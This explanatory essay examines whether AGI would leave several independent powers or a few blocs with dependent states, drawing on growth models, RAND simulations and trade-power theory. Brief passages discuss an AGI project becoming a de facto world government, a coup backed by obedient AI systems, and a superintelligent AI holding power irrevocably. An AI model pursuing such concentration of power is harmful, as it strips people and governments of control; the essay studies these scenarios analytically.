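# After AGI: Several Independent Powers, or a Few Blocs with Dependent States?

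## The two outcomes and how to tell them apart

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks. Some economic models also assume that AGI does physical work through robots. A state with AGI could use it as engineers, officials and weapons designers, in numbers limited mainly by the state's chips and electricity. A state without it would have to buy, rent or copy it. Writers on AI and international politics disagree about how power would then be divided among states. Several states might continue to run their own affairs, or two or three might dominate while the rest rely on one of them for AI and, through AI, for income and security.

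Compute means the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Because the frontier moves, lawmakers who want to regulate it need a measurable definition. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that California's Senate Bill 53 uses the amount of computation that goes into training, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters (the numbers, also called weights, that determine what it does) anyone can download and run without the maker's continuing consent. If a government uses a closed model over the internet, the maker or the maker's own government can cut off access. Nobody can recall an open-weight model that others have already copied, though whoever holds a copy still needs compute to run it and has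 no claim on the next version.

A pole is a state or bloc strong enough that no other can dictate its main choices. A sphere of influence is a group of formally independent states in which one outside power can limit each state's main choices and keep out rival powers. Those states are a dependent periphery if they need the dominant power's technology, markets or protection more than that power needs them.

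A middle power has real economic and administrative weight but does not make frontier models. The usual examples are Japan, France, India and the United Kingdom. Unlike the poorest countries, they have functioning economies and bureaucracies for AI to transform, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Race Worth Winning*. The group has no exact boundary. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, uses the G20 without the United States and China as a shorthand in AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025). That leaves out Taiwan, which makes many of the world's most advanced chips and may have more to bargain with than several G20 members.

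### Three outcomes on one scale

At one end of the scale, a single state dominates. This is one form of what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a "singleton". *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines the term as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A world dictatorship would qualify, but so would a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine, or even a moral code that nearly everyone had adopted and could enforce. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life originating on Earth would eventually form a singleton of some kind, partly because political units have grown from bands to chiefdoms to nation states. He argued that a singleton could stop arms races, but that a bad one would have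 no neighbours to copy, lose people to or be conquered by, as a badly run state does today.

AI offers one route to that end of the scale. In an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI speeds up AI research, a project with a lead in AI can use it to get further ahead. Forethought's research note *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that a large enough explosion could turn the first project to build AGI into a de facto world government. The project would then have what Bostrom in 2014 called a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination" (quoted in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, 2025). The note presents this as one possibility among several. Its likelihood depends on how fast the explosion runs, how long it lasts and how far the project can manage without outsiders.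 Other countries might also preserve a balance of power by threatening war, or by withholding parts that chipmakers need, until the leader shared its model.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes outcomes in which a single agent takes over (a "singleton") from "multipolar" outcomes, in which none does. This distinction is too coarse for a government in Paris or Delhi, because "multipolar" covers both a world split between the United States and China and one in which a dozen states act independently.

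Much of the writing on middle powers in 2025 and 2026 concerns the space between those two worlds. In *The Awareness Gap*, Leicht reports that many observers expect a bipolar economic order in which two great AI powers control the flow of chips and models and compete over spheres of influence. This falls in the middle of the scale, where there are two or three blocs, each with dependants. The AI Frontiers article describes how such a sphere could form. A great power offers a middle power an exclusive deal on access to AI in return for natural resources or manufacturing capacity, on conditions that shut the rival great power out of the market.

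By October 2026, groups resembling such blocs had begun to form. ABC News' *As the US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes a US-led group, Pax Silica, which works on AI supply chains, and a China-inspired one, the World AI Cooperation Organization. The US State Department said that trusted partners in Pax Silica could not also engage substantively in rival initiatives. Kazakhstan had joined both groups within about three weeks. As long as a country can belong to both, neither group is a sphere of influence in the strict sense, because neither leader has excluded the other.

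A multipolar equilibrium, at the far end of the scale, is a lasting arrangement of three or more poles in which none can profitably subdue or outgrow the rest. The poles need not be self-sufficient. Chatham House, a London think tank, concluded in a February 2026 paper on "sovereign AI" that even the United States and China cannot be fully self-sufficient, because the supply chains are too entangled. The two outcomes differ in the position of the states below the top two or three, so counting poles is not enough to tell them apart. Three blocs with a hundred dependants between them would pass the usual textbook test for multipolarity, which is three or more centres of power, but nearly every government would still be taking instructions.

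### Income, share and the power to refuse

Arguments about that position often run together a country's absolute income, its share of world output and its power to refuse a demand.

An invented example shows how the first two measures differ. Suppose a country produces 3% of a world output of 100 units, so its income is 3. AGI then multiplies world output a hundredfold, to 10,000, while the country's share falls to 0.3%. Its income is now 30, so its people are ten times richer on average if the population has not changed. The claims that AGI will "leave the country behind" and "make the country rich" can therefore both be right. Governments may have to choose between raising their country's income and raising its share of world output. Forethought's 2025 essay points out that if the United States blocked its companies from selling advanced technology abroad, it would lower its own output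 but raise its share of the world's, because other countries would catch up more slowly.

Being rich does not by itself give a country the power to refuse a stronger one's demands. In a 2026 newsletter essay on middle powers, Forethought considers a world in which the United States produces 99% of output. It suggests that citizens elsewhere could still be very rich in absolute terms and live free of American interference, provided that something bound the United States not to interfere. Forethought proposes a superintelligent AI that would refuse to help crush other countries, but concedes that making this binding might mean an irrevocable transfer of power to machines, which Americans could reasonably think insane. Without such a constraint, wealth alone would not protect other countries. Reed, introducing a 2026 interview with Leicht, describes a dominant power that wants a country's land,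 a military base, or a resource, and says that a country without economic leverage can do very little about it.

So a dependent state may be rich. Whether its citizens should mind being dependent is a matter of values as much as evidence. Emmanuel Macron, quoted by Chatham House, said that "there is no such thing as happy vassalage". Someone who cares mainly about living standards could reply that a tenfold rise in income is worth some deference. That argument is weaker if the patron can take the income away.

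### Why counting poles is not enough

Political scientists have long tried to quantify the distribution of power. Most have relied on polarity, the number of great powers, although *Polarity in the Context of U.S.-China Competition* finds hardly any consensus on what polarity means or how to measure it. In *Concentration, Polarity, and the Distribution of Power*, Mansfield (1993) argued that scholars should pay more attention to concentration, a separate feature of the distribution, and noted that the field often borrows from the study of markets.

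One measure that economists use for markets carries over easily. Take each state's share of world output (or of compute, or military spending), square the shares, add them up, and divide 1 by the total. The result is the effective number of poles:

N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

Squaring gives large states much more weight than small ones. Seven states with equal output give an N of exactly 7. In a hypothetical world where one state has 45% of output, another has 35%, and twenty more have 1% each, the squares are 0.2025, 0.1225 and twenty times 0.0001. They add up to 0.327, so N is 1/0.327, or about 3.1.

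That figure suggests three poles in a world that has two giants and no third. More seriously, the formula doesn't measure who depends on whom. N would be 3.1 whether all twenty small states were independent or all twenty took orders. Counting blocs instead of states doesn't solve this, because assigning states to blocs requires already knowing who depends on whom. If ten of the small states belong to each giant, for example, the shares become 55% and 45%, and N drops to about 2.0. Even an N of 7 doesn't guarantee independence, since seven states with equal output might all run their hospitals, banks and armies on models that one of the seven owns.

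Three questions get closer to dependence:

1. Who owns the frontier systems that the state relies on?
2. Can the state switch to another supplier?
3. What does it lose if it refuses a demand?

Ownership matters because an owner answers to a government. *Middle power AI agency* (2026), from the US think tank Brookings, recounts that in June 2026 a US export-control directive required the American developer Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. The company could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for all users until the government lifted the controls. Customers abroad lost the service even though they had no dispute with Anthropic. Brookings describes the danger as keeping formal sovereignty while gradually losing practical control over defence, health and industry. It distinguishes dependence, which it thinks middle powers cannot avoid, from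 subordination, which they might avoid.

The difference lies largely in the answer to the second question. A hospital system that can move its data and software to a rival's model in a week depends on AI but not on any one supplier. If the move would take three years, a threat to cut off service next month is serious. The party making the threat must also believe that the alternative is real. Forethought's essay on middle powers argues that China is the only other source of frontier AI, and that American allies will have little leverage over the United States unless they are visibly willing to turn to China. That would be a drastic step for many of them, and the United States may doubt that they would take it.

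The rest depends on how much a state would lose if it were cut off from frontier AI. Suppose a great power demands a naval base, and the smaller state's government would give up 5% of national income to avoid granting it. If losing frontier AI would cost 2% of income, because free models do nearly as well, the government refuses. If it would cost 40%, the government grants the base, and the great power may never need to state the threat openly. Two of the twenty small states in the invented world could have the same income and the same 1% share, and still one would refuse the base while the other would grant it.

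### What the evidence must settle

Which outcome is more plausible turns on a handful of facts about the world, some of which nobody can yet observe.

One factor is the speed of technological diffusion, which is how fast a technology spreads to those who did not develop it, through trade, copying, hiring or theft. Fast diffusion favours several independent powers. Forethought's 2025 essay tentatively concludes that a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world only if it made a concerted effort to stop diffusion, though its author is less sure of this than of any other step in the argument.

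The frontier premium, the gap in usefulness between the best AI systems and open-weight or other cheap alternatives, is closely tied to speed. The term comes from *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Sam Winter-Levy, Alasdair Phillips-Robins and Teddy Tawil, Carnegie Endowment, 2026). The premium depends on more than the lag in months, since being six months behind may hardly matter while progress is slow but could be ruinous during an intelligence explosion. It also varies by task. A country using last year's system may process tax returns perfectly well but lose a cyber conflict.

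The number of independent suppliers also matters, and how to count them depends on whether the concern is price or coercion. Several American companies competing for customers would hold prices down, and foreign buyers would keep more of the gains. But those companies may protect buyers from coercion no better than a single supplier would, because one government can give orders to all of them. In the June 2026 episode, according to Winter-Levy and co-authors, the US administration also appeared to press OpenAI, a rival of Anthropic, into limiting access to its newest model.

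Weaker states have leverage where they hold a chokepoint, a step in a supply chain that few firms or states control and that others cannot quickly replace. Europe, Japan and South Korea supply lithography machines (which print circuits onto chips), wafers and memory that the American industry needs. Forethought wants middle powers to be ready to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China if the United States denies them frontier AI, while Brookings warns that treating chokepoints as a means of pressure would invite the confrontation these states ought to avoid. How long the leverage would last is unclear, since a country with AGI could use its AI to develop substitutes for whatever it has to import.

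Nuclear deterrence might protect a state from invasion even if it had lost all its economic leverage. A country that could still retaliate with nuclear weapons after an attack would be dangerous to invade however small its share of output, unless AI gave the leading power a way to disarm it first. But deterrence would offer less protection against economic pressure. Few governments would threaten nuclear war because a foreign supplier had raised its prices or withheld its newest AI model, and a dominant power could get much of what it wanted by those means.

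## Growth models: when a leader pulls away and when others catch up

Tom Davidson, in an essay Forethought published in August 2025, and Tobias Sytsma, an economist at the US research organisation RAND, in a set of simulations, both directly examine whether an early lead in AI could let one economy leave its rivals far behind. In both, a leader can pull away if progress speeds up further progress and the others cannot copy it fast enough. Davidson leaves open whether they could copy it, while Sytsma's simulations mostly assume an answer. Many economists also doubt that growth will ever become fast enough for this to matter.

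### Why faster growth could widen the gaps

Countries have recently doubled their output about once every 30 years. This is exponential growth, and when two countries grow this way at the same rate, their relative size stays the same. In Davidson's example, the American economy is eight times the size of the British one, and it would still be eight times as large after a century of equal growth.

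AGI could change this because it would let an economy turn output into workers. (Davidson means AI that does physical work as well as cognitive work.) A country that produces more today can buy more machines, but it cannot buy more people. With AGI it could build more chips and robots, which would produce more output, which would pay for more chips and robots. The growth rate would then rise as the economy grew. Davidson represents this with a formula for hyperbolic growth:

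Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is output at the start, t is time and k is a constant. At any moment the growth rate equals k times current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Suppose k is 0.01, country A starts with an output of 2 and country B starts with an output of 1. A initially grows at 2% a year and B at 1%.

| Year | Output of A | Output of B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
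| 20 | 3.3 | 1.25 | 2.7 |
| 40 | 10 | 1.7 | 6 |
| 49 | 100 | 2.0 | 51 |

By year 49, B's output has nearly doubled, but its share of the two countries' total has fallen from a third to about 2%, even though A has done nothing to harm B. In year 50, the formula gives A infinite output. This is impossible, so the formula can describe at most a period of growth before technology or resources run short.

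Davidson also puts the argument in terms of time. At a growth rate of 3% a year, a country whose output is 50% larger than another's is 14 years ahead. If both follow the same accelerating path, it stays 14 years ahead. Once output doubles every two years, a 14-year lead is seven doublings, which makes the leader's output 128 times larger. The argument therefore depends on output doubling every couple of years at some point. Davidson finds that plausible because he thinks AI labour and physical infrastructure might both double within weeks at the limits of technology.

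Adding a third country to the example helps distinguish a world with one dominant state from one with two. Suppose C starts with 1.9, just behind A. By year 40, A has 10, C has 7.9 and B has 1.7, so A and C's combined share of the total has risen from 80% to 91%. That looks like a two-bloc world, but by year 49 A has 100 and C only about 28. On these assumptions, a close second stays near the leader for a long time and then falls behind quickly. Whether it survives as a rival depends on how early the acceleration reaches its limits.

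### Trade and the 50% threshold

The formula treats each country as if it traded with nobody. If countries trade, the trading bloc grows as a single economy. A country with a quarter of world output could not outgrow the rest by going alone, because the rest could trade among themselves and form a larger, faster-growing economy. A leader would need more than half of world output to shut the others out without being outgrown.

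Davidson thinks the leader in AI might come to produce more than half of world output. An eightfold rise in its output relative to everyone else's, a factor he borrows from Britain's industrial rise, would give the United States about 72% of world output, or China two thirds. Allies could also reach a majority by pooling their economies. He puts the United States at 25% of world output, the European Union at 15%, Japan at 4%, the United Kingdom at 3%, Canada at 2% and Australia at 1.5%. These shares total 50.5%, so the bloc would lose its majority if even Australia stayed out. Members might also worry that part of the bloc would later abandon them.

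A majority of world output would not make a country self-sufficient either. If the United States cut itself off, it would have to rediscover what ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, has learned before it could produce more chips. Davidson replies that the setback could be brief. He imagines a sudden break in trade that cuts every country's output to a third. The United States would still have a majority of world output, and if its economy doubled every year, it would recover in about 19 months.

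That reply depends on the damage being equal. Suppose the United States has 60 units of output and everyone else has 40. If the break costs the United States two-thirds of its output but the others only one-third of theirs, the United States has 20 units against their 27 or so and is no longer the larger economy. Davidson thinks a gradual withdrawal from trade is more plausible than a sudden one. It would spare the leader the shock but give the others more time to learn what the leader knows.

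### Whether followers could copy fast enough

Followers can grow quickly by copying technology instead of inventing it. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for long periods by adopting existing technology. Davidson expects the same with AI, and gives some early examples. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on training techniques from American companies. When OpenAI announced o1, a model that spends extra computing time on reasoning before it answers, the announcement alone made similar systems much easier to build. Followers can also train another model on the outputs of one they rent, or take apart a robot they buy.

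He also expects much of the new industry to be built outside the leading country, because most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials are outside it. American AI might direct German workers in converting existing German plants to make robots, and those robots would then build the next generation in Germany. The machines and much of the know-how would be in Germany, no matter who kept the profits.

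Each such sale reduces the American lead, which is why Davidson thinks only a concerted effort could stop diffusion. If the sales were banned, Chinese companies might also take the business. Davidson can imagine a small group imposing a ban after a coup, with obedient AI systems running the state. He thinks it more likely that the United States and its allies would extend their export controls on chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. That would produce a dominant bloc but leave open how power would be divided within it.

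Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, thinks Davidson overestimates diffusion. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) used historical analogies to argue that a leader could come to dominate even if AI progress were fairly gradual. He later called one of that post's key arguments "importantly flawed" and offered an improved version in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. In an exchange with Davidson about the 2025 essay, he argued that people copy at human speed. If engineers need six months to understand a rival's product, and the rival is moving at 100 times the normal pace, their copy will be as out of date as a 50-year-old design is now. He also expected leaks to stop, because AI systems would hold the secrets instead of people. He thought a six-month lead might be enough for China, or maybe even Israel, to outgrow the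 rest of the world, provided that nobody attacked or blockaded it.

Davidson answered that the followers would have AI too, either their own or rented from American companies competing for customers. If AI speeds up invention a hundredfold, he argued, it should speed up copying about as much, since a copier starts with more clues. Kokotajlo replied that a follower's AI would be months behind, which would make it far slower at research in an explosion as fast as the one in AI 2027. Davidson partly conceded this. He estimated that a six-month lead at that speed might be equivalent to having a thousand times as many researchers, each thinking four times faster, and agreed that German companies using Chinese AI might well copy too slowly. But he expected software progress to level off eventually. Germany would then get AI about as good as the leader's, and it would have time to catch up if the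 build-up of robots and factories still had years to run.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models diffusion, the progress a follower makes by copying the leader, with an equation. The follower's monthly progress equals its own research plus a fixed fraction, about 0.106, of the gap between it and the leader. A follower six months behind initially gets 81% of its progress from diffusion. If the leader stopped, that follower would still need 12 months to catch up, because there is less to copy as the gap closes. Gan chose the parameters to fit a scenario, so the 81% is an illustration rather than a measurement.

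Gan measures capability on a scale from 0, where AI automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leader covers the first half of this scale in about 15 months and the second half in about three. A follower that does no research of its own stops falling further behind when its monthly gains from diffusion equal the leader's monthly progress. At the leader's average speed in the first half, that happens at a gap of about 0.3. At its average speed in the second half, it would happen only at a gap of 1.6, which is more than the whole scale. So a rate of copying that stops the gap from growing at first would be far too slow later, unless copying sped up as well. Davidson expects it to, while Kokotajlo expects that it mostly would not.

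The other dispute is about physical production. Davidson originally guessed that robots and factories would double about once a year just after AGI. To see whether a single company could outgrow the world, he imagined one with $1 trillion of physical capital and a nine-month lead over its rivals in AI. Its capital would have to double every month to pass the roughly $400 trillion that everyone else owns. After the exchange he found this more plausible, because by the end of a software explosion the company would have better AI and more time to have experimented with robots. He still thought it unlikely. Much depends on whether factories and robots could double in under three months around the time software progress levels off, and nobody has evidence on that.

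Even a temporary lead could have permanent effects if the leader used it to claim resources that others cannot copy, such as those in space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. Suppose faster growth gave the United States 90% of world output. If technology then reached its limits, American growth would stall and other countries would eventually catch up. But if the United States had already taken 90% of the solar system's resources, its share of output would stay near 90% even after everyone had the same technology. Davidson is less sure that a country could use space to become dominant in the first place. Unless moving first brought a large advantage, a country with 60% of world output might be able to take only 60% of the new resources. Other countries would also have strong reasons to stop it from taking more.

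### RAND's model of two competing blocs

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) looks for other ways a lead could grow. He defines the title phrase as a situation in which gaps between two economies widen by themselves until the follower has no feasible way to restore the balance in time to matter. The term refers to the capacity for dominance, whether or not the leader wants to use it.

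His model has a leading bloc and a following bloc. AGI in it is a perfect substitute for human labour in all production, physical work included. The model tracks three gaps between the blocs: in the quality of their technology (Δx), in how widely they deploy AI (Δz) and in hardware (Δh). Together with capital, these determine the income gap (Δy). All the gaps are differences in natural logarithms, so 0 means that the blocs are equal and 0.69 means that the leader has twice as much. The three gaps change each year as follows:

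- Technology: change in Δx = φ + λxΔx + β × min(Δz, Δh)
- Deployment: change in Δz = ξ + ρΔx + λzΔz − τ × max(Δz − Δh, 0)
- Hardware: change in Δh = ψ + μΔy + λhΔh

The terms φ, ξ and ψ represent the leader's head start, which lasts between three months and two years and then fades. Each λ sets how a gap affects its own growth. With λx at −0.14, for example, copying and catch-up would halve a technology gap in about five years. Sytsma represents an intelligence explosion with a positive λx, which means that better AI helps the leader improve its AI faster than the follower can catch up.

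The remaining terms link the gaps. A bloc that runs more AI learns more from it and so improves its technology (β). Better technology makes AI worth using more widely (ρ). If the deployment gap outgrows the hardware gap, a shortage of chips, data centres or energy holds deployment back (τ). A richer bloc spends part of its extra income on more hardware (μ).

These links can produce runaway growth even without an intelligence explosion. Sytsma calls the simplest case the flywheel. Suppose that hardware is plentiful and that both λx and λz are negative, so that each gap would close if left alone. A technology lead then supports a deployment lead of ρ/|λz| times its own size. That deployment lead adds β times as much to the technology lead each year, while copying takes away |λx| times the technology lead. The lead grows if the addition is larger than the loss:

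βρ > λxλz

When λx = −0.14 and λz = −0.2, λxλz is 0.028. If β is 0.1 and ρ is 0.2, βρ is 0.02, which is below 0.028, so the lead fades. Doubling β raises βρ to 0.04, which is above 0.028, so the lead grows without limit.

When hardware is scarce, extra income matters more. The leader can use its income to buy hardware, run more AI on it, learn from the experience and earn still more. If capital adjusts quickly, the lead grows when:

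βμ > λx(λh + μ)

When β is 0.5, λx is −0.14 and λh is −0.2, a μ of 0.02 makes the left side 0.01 and the right side about 0.025, so the follower catches up. A μ of 0.08 makes them 0.04 and about 0.017, so the leader pulls away. Sytsma scales μ to the share of national output that a bloc adds to its AI infrastructure each year, so these values correspond roughly to spending 2% and 8% of output. A chip shortage therefore need not equalise the two blocs, because the richer one can spend enough to overcome it first.

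### What the simulations found, and what they cannot show

Nobody knows the true values of these parameters, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges. He ran the model 4,000 times, for 20 years each. The runs cover four lengths of head start and two speeds at which investment responds to higher productivity. He flagged the runs in which the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's. If the two start with equal incomes, the leader must grow about 26 percentage points a year faster to reach that ratio in 20 years.

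| Head start | Converge, fast investment | Reach 100-fold gap, fast investment | Converge, slow investment | Reach 100-fold gap, slow investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4% | 45.8% | 23.6% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 20.2% | 52.8% | 22.2% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 20.6% | 56.6% | 20.0% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 21.6% | 62.0% | 20.2% | 58.4% |

A longer head start hardly changes how often the blocs converge, but it makes extreme gaps more common. Slow investment mostly delays the divergence. Of the 2,024 runs that reached the 100-fold mark, 1,942 (96%) included an intelligence explosion, and these took about ten years on average. Reinvestment in hardware drove another 80, which tended to take longer, and the flywheel alone drove the remaining two. The flywheel condition is easy to meet in the ranges Sytsma chose, since λxλz never exceeds 0.108 and βρ averages 0.25. But a shortage of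 hardware soon limits wider deployment, and the reinvestment loop takes over.

In the table, about half the runs end with somebody dominating, but that share is not a reliable estimate of the real chance because it depends heavily on how Sytsma drew λx. He drew it uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, so five eighths of the runs, about 2,500, assume self-reinforcing progress from the start. Nearly four in five of these reached a 100-fold gap. Of the other 1,500 or so, only 82 did, or about one in eighteen, while more than half converged. If self-reinforcing progress has a one-in-ten chance and the rest of the model is right, the chance of a 100-fold gap is about 13%.

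The top of that range is a guess. Sytsma starts from an estimate that automating AI research would make software progress three to six times faster, and uses a factor of four. He then assumes that half of software progress matters for technology in general and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader after others have copied the rest. This gives 0.53, which he rounds down to 0.50. If only a twentieth stayed with the leader, the figure would be about 0.1, and with uniform draws only about a quarter of the runs would assume self-reinforcing progress. Davidson and Kokotajlo disagree about how much the followers manage to copy, and the simulations cannot settle that dispute because they take the amount as given.

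Some runs counted as divergent produced only modest gaps. Between 16% and 38% of runs, depending on the set-up, diverged without reaching the 100-fold mark. In these runs, the leader's income after 20 years averaged only 1.3 times the follower's, a smaller gap than many between independent countries today. Sytsma notes that if catching up became easier as the gap grew, runaway divergence would become a very large but finite gap.

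The model contains only two economies and no detailed trade between them. This is its most serious limitation for choosing between several powers and a few blocs, because it cannot show how many separate centers of power would survive. If an American-led bloc and a Chinese-led bloc converged, France and India might be independent of both or dependent on one of them. A 100-fold gap between the leader and "the follower" would also leave open how countries within the following bloc relate to one another. Sytsma acknowledges that trade could amplify or dampen the gaps. A follower that could import the leader's AI products might gain income from them but lose some of its reason to develop its own.

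He also tested what a follower could do once the leader's income had reached five times its own. One package, "full-stack denial", slows the leader's research and limits its access to hardware. At medium strength, it prevented a 100-fold gap in 67.5% of the cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only 6.2% of those with one. A second package, "ecosystem containment", uses technical standards, procurement rules and limits on vendors to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. Even at full strength, it prevented only 19.3% of the 100-fold gaps without an explosion and under 1% of those with one. Earlier action worked better, and strong denial imposed early prevented about a quarter of the 100-fold gaps even in explosion cases.

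The measures do little against an explosion partly because they are small. Medium-strength denial lowers λx by 0.04, but λx can be as high as 0.50 in explosion runs, so progress in most of those runs remains self-reinforcing. The stronger results without an explosion come from only about 80 runs. They also depend on the assumption that a country with a fifth of the leader's income could restrict the leader's supply of chips. It could do this only if it or its allies still controlled a chokepoint that the leader had not replaced.

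### Reasons to doubt explosive growth

Both arguments need AI to stand in for people almost completely. In an appendix, Sytsma lets AI replace people imperfectly. Let a be the amount of AI labour per person and η its productivity relative to a person. Effective labour per person is then:

(1 + (ηa)^ε)^(1/ε), with ε = (σ − 1)/σ

The elasticity σ measures how easily AI can replace human work. Sytsma finds that imperfect replacement weakens the feedback loops while people still matter to production, and that this weakening fades as AI comes to do most of the work. That is true if σ is above 1. Suppose AI does as much work as 100 people for every actual person. With σ = 2, another 1% of AI adds about 0.9% to effective labour. With σ = 0.5, it adds about 0.01%, and each addition is worth less as the amount of AI grows, because human labour has become the bottleneck.

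Some economists think that production as a whole works more like the second case. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, divide production into tasks that are all essential, with an elasticity between tasks below 1. They call the scarce tasks "weak links". With ten equally important tasks and an elasticity of 0.5, output doubles if machines do five of them at no cost and without limit, and rises tenfold if they do nine. If the displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, output rises fourfold and a hundredfold, respectively, but it stays finite until machines do all ten tasks.

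Jones and Tonetti fit their model to the past 70 years of American growth and run it forward. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. In their extreme case, the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, and income becomes infinite in about 2060. So they do not rule out an explosion, but in their model it comes slowly. Their figures are preliminary and rest partly on asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks industry had automated in each year, which they call a "heroic measurement".

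Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) recounts Jones's point that a desktop computer today has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet the American economy kept growing at about 2% a year. Jones (2026) writes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers invert matrices "at lightning speed", but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. He concludes that large gains will come only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

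Forecasters tend to agree. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), by the Forecasting Research Institute and co-authors, surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The median member of each group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 and American economic growth of 2.5% a year. Official and private forecasters typically predict 2.0% over the medium run and 1.7% over the long run. If one country grew at 2.5% and another at 1.7% for 50 years, the first country's output relative to the second's would rise by a factor of about 1.5. At 2.5% a year, output would double in 28 years, whereas Davidson's argument needs it to double in about two years.

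Critics of the weak-links view mostly dispute how soon the weak links will disappear. The blog essay *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) traces much of the disagreement over growth to economists' belief that such bottlenecks are serious. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest of Jones's scenarios, because it expects automation to come sooner. AGI that did essentially all cognitive work would by definition remove many of the weak links. Permits, construction and experiments that take a fixed amount of time might remain weak links, and so might manual work if robots lagged behind.

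Jones and Tonetti model a single economy, so their results apply only indirectly to competition between countries. If they are right about the timing, followers would have decades to copy the leader's technology while growth was still slow. The danger would come at the end of that period, when one country automated its last bottlenecks before the others and began to grow so much faster that they could not keep up by copying.

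## Trade and bargaining models: who keeps the gains and who can make demands

Davidson expects American companies to sell AGI's services worldwide, while Sytsma's model contains almost no trade. If Davidson is right, trade could make the buyers much richer, but it would also let the leader withhold those services from them.

### How trade becomes power

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) that a country has influence over a trading partner if losing the trade would be costly for the partner. He had in mind Nazi Germany's trade with its smaller neighbours. Suppose two countries, one with an income of 100 and the other with an income of 2,000, each gain 10 a year from trading with each other. Ending the trade would cost the first 10% of its income and the second 0.5%. Although they gain equally, only the larger one can comfortably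 threaten to end the trade. Liu and Yang (2025), in *International Power*, build a modern version of this argument, in which trading countries can fall into disputes and demand concessions by threatening to withhold trade. Power in their model comes from the imbalance in how much each side depends on imports from the other.

Hirschman also described a "supply effect", in which a country can use trade to build up stocks and shift its purchases towards partners it trusts, making it harder to threaten. Barry Eichengreen, in an essay on interest.co.nz, sees the same behaviour today in stockpiles of rare earths and the drive for self-sufficiency in semiconductors. AI is harder to stockpile, because a government can store chips and copies of open-weight models but can't store next year's frontier model.

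Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, extend Hirschman's argument from pairs of countries to networks, such as those that carry payments and data. These networks tend to develop a few hubs with far more connections than other points in the network. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or shut others out (the "chokepoint effect"). Farrell and Newman think the resulting imbalances last, whereas liberal scholars such as Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye had expected dependence to be largely mutual and imbalances to shrink as the gaps in the networks filled in.

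A state with authority over a hub also needs domestic institutions that can give the hub orders. Farrell and Newman found that the United States and its allies could both collect information from financial messaging and exclude other countries from it, as long as they agreed among themselves. The United States could collect information from the internet without its allies' consent, but it had no institutions for forcing companies to shut other states out.

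Frontier AI seems to allow both effects. A foreign ministry that sends its documents to an American model exposes them to a company under American jurisdiction, and the directive of June 2026 suggests that Washington has the legal means to cut customers off. Chips are more like financial messaging, in that the United States would need Dutch, Japanese, South Korean and Taiwanese cooperation to control the whole supply, which gives those governments a say in how Washington uses the chokepoint.

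### What a dominant state can demand

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Framework for Geoeconomics*, model a dominant state, or hegemon, that makes take-it-or-leave-it offers to the foreign firms and governments that buy from its companies. The terms can include payments, higher prices, limits on whom the buyer trades with, and political concessions. The buyer accepts only if:

value of accepting ≥ value of refusing

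This "participation constraint" limits the hegemon's power. The hegemon gets the most power from inputs that many buyers use, that add a lot of value and that have poor substitutes. Clayton and colleagues mention oil, gas, rare earths and the dollar payment system. Frontier models would fit this description if the frontier premium were large.

In Clayton and colleagues' main model, the hegemon's power comes from enforcing contracts. Suppose a foreign bank could gain 12 by cheating an American AI company, perhaps by training a rival model on its outputs, but would lose future business worth 10. The AI company foresees this and refuses to sell. The bank could also gain 3 by cheating an American cloud company and would again lose 10, so that trade goes ahead. If the US government gets both companies to drop any customer that cheats either of them, cheating both would gain the bank 15 but lose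 it 20. The bank therefore stays honest, and the AI company can safely sell to it. The government can charge the bank up to 5 for making the sale possible, provided the sale is worth at least that much to the bank. A higher charge would make cheating attractive again. Clayton and colleagues prove that a hegemon never loses by combining all its available threats. A country whose companies supply AI, chips, cloud services and payments therefore has an advantage over four countries that supply one each.

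A hegemon can create value as well as take it. *Comment on Putting Economics Back into Geoeconomics (2026)* cites the political scientist Stephen Krasner's observation that a hegemon can make everybody better off and still choose the division of gains closest to its ideal.

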